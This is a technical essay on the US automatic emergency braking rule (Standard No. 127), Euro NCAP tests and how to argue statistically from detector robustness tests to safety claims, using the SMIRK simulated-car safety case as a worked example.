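*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, distinguishes the speeds at which the system must operate from those at which it must pass a test. Automatic braking must operate between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In tests with a stationary vehicle ahead, the car must avoid contact at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes about a second after the warning.

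NHTSA may select any speed within a test's range, so a manufacturer cannot tune the system to a few known speeds. When the target vehicle is stationary, the approach starts five seconds before the expected impact, or 111 m away at 80 km/h. The vehicle tests take place only in daylight, but the rule also requires pedestrian braking in the dark, which testers check separately with low beams and high beams.

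The rule defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's own lamps. No tests take place between those limits, such as on a street lit to 10 lux or a road at dusk with 100 lux. Testers also do not drive within 25 degrees of directly towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. The rule excludes rain, fog and smoke, and the track must be dry and the sensors and windshield clean.

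These limits make the tests repeatable, but they also apply to the performance requirements. A car that brakes for every dummy on the track can comply with the rule even if it performs badly in fog or low sun. The rule does require the car to warn the driver if obstructed sensors reduce its performance, but that requirement does not mention glare, which is one of the conditions in NHTSA's EA26002 investigation.

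The rule also limits unnecessary braking. In one test, the car approaches a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and its system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. Testers keep the car away from bridges and overhead signs. However, truck drivers have reported false braking for the shadows of overpasses, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking magazine report. They were commenting on emergency braking for heavy vehicles, which this rule does not cover, but if passenger cars have the same weakness, the prescribed tests are unlikely to reveal it.

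Most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029. In a notice announced on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 1, 2031. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled but describes a proposal open for public comment. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

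NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary physical tests in which 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The main industry association had challenged the rule in court in January 2025. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026), the case had been on hold since February 2025.

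### Consumer ratings

Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups, buys cars, tests them and publishes star ratings. A car can legally be sold in Europe with a poor rating or none. The table compares the US rule with the pedestrian tests in Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol. Euro NCAP introduced a new rating scheme in 2026, so the right-hand column may not match its current test conditions.

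| Condition | US Standard No. 127 | Euro NCAP, 2023 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | More than 2,000 lux |
| Night | At most 0.2 lux, with low and high beams tested separately | Background light below 1 lux, with street lamps on for crossing adults |
| Weather | No rain, fog or smoke | Dry, with visibility of more than 1 km |
| Car speed | System must operate from 10 to 73 km/h | Tests from 10 to 60 km/h for a crossing adult |
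| Consequence | Compliance required for sale | Points towards a star rating |

The two sets of tests therefore show different things about how a car performs at night. Street lamps can make a pedestrian visible before the headlamps reach them, so a good score in Euro NCAP's crossing tests does not show that the car would stop on an unlit road. Passing in the dark under the US rule does not show how the car copes with the uneven light and shadows of a lit street. A safety case that cites one of these results needs to state the test lighting.

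NHTSA runs the United States' own consumer programme, the New Car Assessment Program. In late 2024 the agency decided to add pedestrian emergency braking from the 2026 model year, but it later postponed this by one model year in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The delay did not change the compliance date of Standard No. 127, because the rating programme and the binding rule are legally separate, even though both test emergency braking.

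## Arguing from a robustness result to a safety claim

A developer might argue: "This detector passed its robustness tests, so its contribution to risk is acceptable." The conclusion follows only if five further statements are true:

1. The tests cover the conditions in which the car will operate.
2. The digital changes reproduce what the sensor would record.
3. The detector's results determine how the vehicle behaves.
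4. The sample is large and varied enough to support the claimed failure rate.
5. In service, the car notices when conditions depart from those tested.

If each statement had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time.

### Weighting miss rates by exposure

Suppose a car operates only by day, and its developer has measured how often the detector misses a pedestrian in altered recordings. An encounter counts as missed if the detector does not find the pedestrian before the car comes within braking distance of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

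| Condition | Share of encounters | Missed | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Low sun | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.45% |

Fog accounts for 2% of encounters with pedestrians but 44% of the misses. A benchmark that weighted the three conditions equally would give a miss rate of 4%, about nine times the rate for this car. In a valley where fog made up 30% of encounters and ordinary daylight 62%, the same detector would miss 3.2% of pedestrians.

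The shares have to be based on encounters with pedestrians, whereas weather records are based on hours. If half as many people walk when it is foggy, fog's share of encounters is about half its share of hours.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a published method that works the same way. Engineers list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulate the system's response and add up the expected number of undesired events. The method's developers concluded that researchers still need to establish which kinds of scenario a complete assessment must include.

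### Whether the tests cover the operating conditions

A systematic list of test conditions supports a safety claim better than a collection of difficult images does. In 2025, Shahbeigi and colleagues proposed a situation-coverage method that produces such a list for camera faults. Experts choose the relevant faults and give each a few states, such as normal, low and high for a scratched lens. Software then lists the combinations and removes the impossible ones. Each remaining combination becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement, for example that the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing 50 m ahead under that combination of faults. An assessor can then see which combinations nobody has tested.

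The proposal comes without experiments, and its example has gaps. The example combines faults only within its five groups, so no row contains both low light and a scratched lens. It also has no entry for fog, and the underlying list of faults leaves out reflections that produce ghost objects. Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude faults that only slow the frame rate or drop frames, because these do not change the picture, but a run of dropped frames can still make a tracker delete a pedestrian.

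Even if every listed condition has been tested, the list may omit one that nobody thought of, like the reflective strips in the IIHS tests. If 1% of encounters, previously counted as ordinary daylight, involve an unlisted condition in which the detector misses half the pedestrians, the total miss rate rises from 0.45% to 0.95%.

Developers can estimate how much their list leaves out by recording a random sample of ordinary driving, assigning each encounter to a row and counting those that fit none. If five encounters in 1,000 fit no row, a cautious developer would assume that the detector misses all five and add 0.5 percentage points to the total. Betschinske and colleagues found several published measures of coverage but no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage.

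### Whether altered images match what the sensor records

In the safety-case method Assurance 2.0, this step is a "substitution", which Chen and colleagues describe as replacing one claim with another that is equivalent or more useful. The developer replaces a claim about a camera on the road with one about altered images. This substitution is well supported for the outline of a flat sign but much less so for light and weather, as the comparison of synthetic and real fog showed.

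If the detector misses three times as many pedestrians in low sun with a real camera as it does on the altered images, its miss rate there is 6% instead of 2%. Low sun then contributes 0.48% instead of 0.16%, and the total rises from 0.45% to 0.77%. A developer with a limit of 0.5% would have to reject a detector that had passed on its digital results. The same threefold error would raise the total to 0.85% in fog, but only to 0.63% in ordinary daylight. Physical tests are therefore most useful in low sun and fog, even though the car seldom drives in either.

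As the small-car experiments showed, the developer cannot measure the factor of three once and apply it everywhere. Each condition needs its own physical trials, and the estimate should use the upper confidence limit of the measured miss rate. If the detector misses 12 pedestrians in 200 staged encounters in low sun, the measured rate is 6%, but the true rate could be almost 10% (one-sided 95% confidence). Using that upper limit would put the total just over 1%.

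Recorded drives avoid part of the problem because the images come from a real camera. Betschinske and colleagues report that companies commonly replay them to test new software. Replay is no longer a full substitute when the company changes the camera's resolution or mounting position. They found one claim, in a 2021 company press release, of a system that converts old recordings into what a new sensor would have captured, but no published details of how it works.

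### From a missed detection to harm

A car cannot brake for a pedestrian that none of its sensors has detected, so the detector's errors matter for safety. However, the share of missed frames was a poor guide to whether the simulated car stopped at a stop sign. Counting missed encounters instead of missed frames, as in the estimate, removes much of this problem but still leaves out the planner, the brakes and other road users.

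Developers can make the remaining steps explicit. Betschinske and colleagues set out a formula from ISO 21448 for the highest acceptable rate of a hazardous behaviour:

R = A / (P_exposed × P_uncontrolled × P_severe).

A is the acceptable rate of harm. The three probabilities are the chance that someone is in a position to be hurt when the behaviour occurs, the chance that nobody then prevents the accident, and the chance that the result is severe enough to count.

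Suppose a car sometimes brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, and the developer accepts one serious rear-end collision per 10 million km as a result. Another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions are serious. Needless braking therefore causes a serious collision 1% of the time, so the car may brake needlessly once every 100,000 km. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes about 300,000 km without needless braking. Testing the collision rate directly would take about 30 million km without a serious collision.

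The saving depends on the three probabilities, which the system itself may affect. If the detector mistakes the shadows of overpasses for obstacles, it will brake mainly on busy roads, where another vehicle is close behind in far more than 20% of cases. Closed-loop tests can reveal such links, provided the simulated misses cluster as real ones do.

### How many independent trials a rate needs

If the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p, the chance that it misses none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

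(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Zero misses in 3,000 encounters therefore support a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. At 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, so the same claim would need 4,600 encounters without a miss.

A single miss ends such a test. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer may not keep testing until the average looks good again, because every extension gives a poor system another chance to pass by luck. The developer can decide in advance to allow one miss, but the test then needs about 4,700 encounters to support a miss rate of at most 0.1%, compared with 3,000 if no misses are allowed.

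Frames of one video are not independent trials. The 30 mph approach in the opening stop-sign example produces about 45 frames, and in a similar approach to a pedestrian, every frame would show the same coat, background and light. If the frames of an approach all succeed or fail together, a hundred approaches without a miss count as only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/100, or 3%. Treating all 4,500 frames as independent would give 3/4,500, or 0.07%. Approaches can also depend on one another. A hundred runs towards one dummy on one afternoon test detection of that dummy in that light, and are weak evidence about other people on other days.

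Ordinary daylight, the safest condition in the exposure estimate, needs the largest sample. If its 0.1% miss rate came from one miss in 1,000 encounters, the true rate could be as high as 0.47%. With daylight's 90% share, that rate would contribute 0.43%, almost as much as the original total for all three conditions.

For a rare condition, the developer can separately estimate how often it occurs and the miss rate when it does. A test team could stage 300 encounters in fog, whereas ordinary driving would take 15,000 encounters to produce that many. Betschinske and colleagues give the rule for combining the two estimates. If each has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the combined claim has at least 95% confidence.

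Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways of reducing the distance a developer has to drive. One is to measure how close the system came to failing in near misses and extrapolate to actual failures. In earlier studies this needed much less driving than waiting for failures, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten have gaps or other substantial weaknesses and that no alternative can fully replace road driving. They describe their ratings as subjective, and the supplier Continental funded the work.

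### Failure records without failure types

Companies also use operational records to support a claimed rate, but the records may lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard, but a log might show only that it failed.

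They use conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a full probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the data. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target. The calculation then finds the lowest confidence that any starting distribution consistent with those statements could give after it is updated with the data.

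The result can nevertheless be too optimistic when the log omits the type of failure. In a simplified example, a monitor is either good or poor. A good monitor fails once in 100,000 decisions, always by raising a false alarm. A poor one fails once in 1,000 decisions, and half of its failures are missed hazards. An assessor is 90% confident that the monitor is good, and the log records one failure in 10,000 decisions. If the log omits the type of failure, the low failure count raises the assessor's confidence to 99.9%. But if the failure was a missed hazard, confidence should drop to zero, because a good monitor never misses a hazard.

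In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, the missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can matter a great deal. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knows the type of failure, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as in the calculation without types. This assumes that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at some tiny minimum rate. Without that assumption, as in the simplified example, no number of further successes restores confidence.

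An assessor who has only the coarse log can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. If the lowest result is zero, the log supports no claim at this level, and someone has to label the failures. That can be difficult, because if the car braked and nothing happened, the log does not show whether it needed to brake.

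Salako and Muhammad also found that when the assessor doubts that the decisions are independent, confidence first rises as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long record without failures may mean that the monitor is excellent, or that the car stayed in easy conditions. Their analysis covers the monitor's error rate, but not how that rate translates into hazards per kilometre.

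### Detecting unfamiliar conditions in service

A car that detects fog can slow down or hand over control. If it does so safely in 90% of foggy encounters, fog contributes 0.02% to the estimate instead of 0.20%, and the total falls from 0.45% to 0.27%.

This assumes that the monitor and the detector fail independently, but both usually rely on the same camera. Suppose the 10% of foggy encounters that the monitor misses are those in which fog appears suddenly, and the detector misses half the pedestrians in those encounters. Fog then still contributes 0.10%, five times as much as if the failures were independent. NHTSA is investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's cameras and warning software.

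A developer can test the monitor separately, with its own limits for missed conditions and false alarms. The tests should include conditions that the engineers deliberately left out of the monitor's training. The most informative figure is the detector's miss rate in the encounters that the monitor let through, because only those misses remain in the estimate.

### SMIRK, a safety case for a simulated car

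In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they describe as a complete safety case for the machine-learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor, which they call a safety cage, then checks whether the object resembles the training images. The car brakes only if both checks succeed. The team followed all six stages of AMLAS, produced the 34 items of evidence it prescribes and released the software, the images and the argument.

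The SMIRK team claims that the component meets its safety requirements within a very small operational design domain: a single-lane rural road, a clear sky with the sun overhead, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The team states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

These limits make two of the five statements much easier to support. The evidence doesn't need to cover fog or low sun, because the domain excludes them, and rendered images are the right evidence because the claim concerns a simulated camera. But the case therefore provides little evidence about whether the detector would find a real person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's backgrounds vary very little and that they gave every pedestrian the same radar signature.

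The sample is also smaller than it looks. The final test used 202,712 images of pedestrians, but these came from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. If the detector had missed none, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 0.0015% if each image counts as a trial, or 0.16% if each walk does. A claim about people outside the test rests on only three trials, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The walks also follow a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, so they are not a random sample of what happens on a road.

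In the driving tests, the car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian but hit the pedestrian in two. In one of those two, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Half a second of braking at 6 m/s² would have reduced its speed by 3 m/s, so the brakes can have had almost no effect before impact. Both collisions count as passes because the test only required the car to start braking. A limit on impact speed would have measured harm better.

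The safety cage prevented needless braking but also rejected some pedestrians. Within 80 m, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23. Within 50 m, it increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the additional misses were images of the construction worker, a figure that was not in the training images. Once the cage rejects an object, it rejects it in every later frame. The car still braked in the four driving tests with the construction worker, so the rejections did not affect those outcomes.

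The cage also runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed. An early version processed the whole image and showed promise in recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but could not tell simple shapes from pedestrians. The final version processes only the area around the detected object, and the driving tests used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in clear daylight.

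One of the recorded passes depends on which limit applies. Under the written requirement, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may contain more than one frame in which the system misses a pedestrian. In the final test, the figure was 2.3% with the cage active and 0.13% without it. The 2.3% is recorded as a pass in the results table, where the limit is 3%. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the team published its requirements and results in full.

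### Why attacks do not fit into the estimate

SMIRK's safety case excludes deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does. Adding them to the exposure table would require an estimate of how common they are, which weather records and traffic counts can't provide. Suppose a printed T-shirt hides its wearer from the detector in 60% of encounters. The new row would add 0.006% if one pedestrian in 10,000 wore the shirt, but 0.6%, more than everything else in the table, if one in 100 did. That share could change within days if someone published the pattern.

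Attackers also choose patterns that work, so an average over all patterns understates the risk, as it did for the vulnerable commercial car. A successful pattern could affect every car with the same software wherever people copy it, whereas fog affects only the cars in one area.

Insurers estimate burglary rates from past claims, although burglars choose their targets. Developers could estimate attack rates in a similar way if altered signs became common enough to count. Until then, the safety case needs a separate claim about what an attacker with stated knowledge, equipment and time can achieve. For example, it might claim that no pattern up to a given size, designed with full access to the detector, hides a pedestrian throughout the braking distance in more than one trial in 100. The situation-coverage table cannot represent such a claim because it records malicious attacks only as true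 or false.

Testing that claim means searching for the most effective pattern, and the 3/n rule puts no limit on how well a pattern the search missed could work. If all 30 tested patterns fail, the rule gives an upper limit of about 10% on the success rate of patterns drawn at random from the same source, but an attacker has no reason to choose at random.
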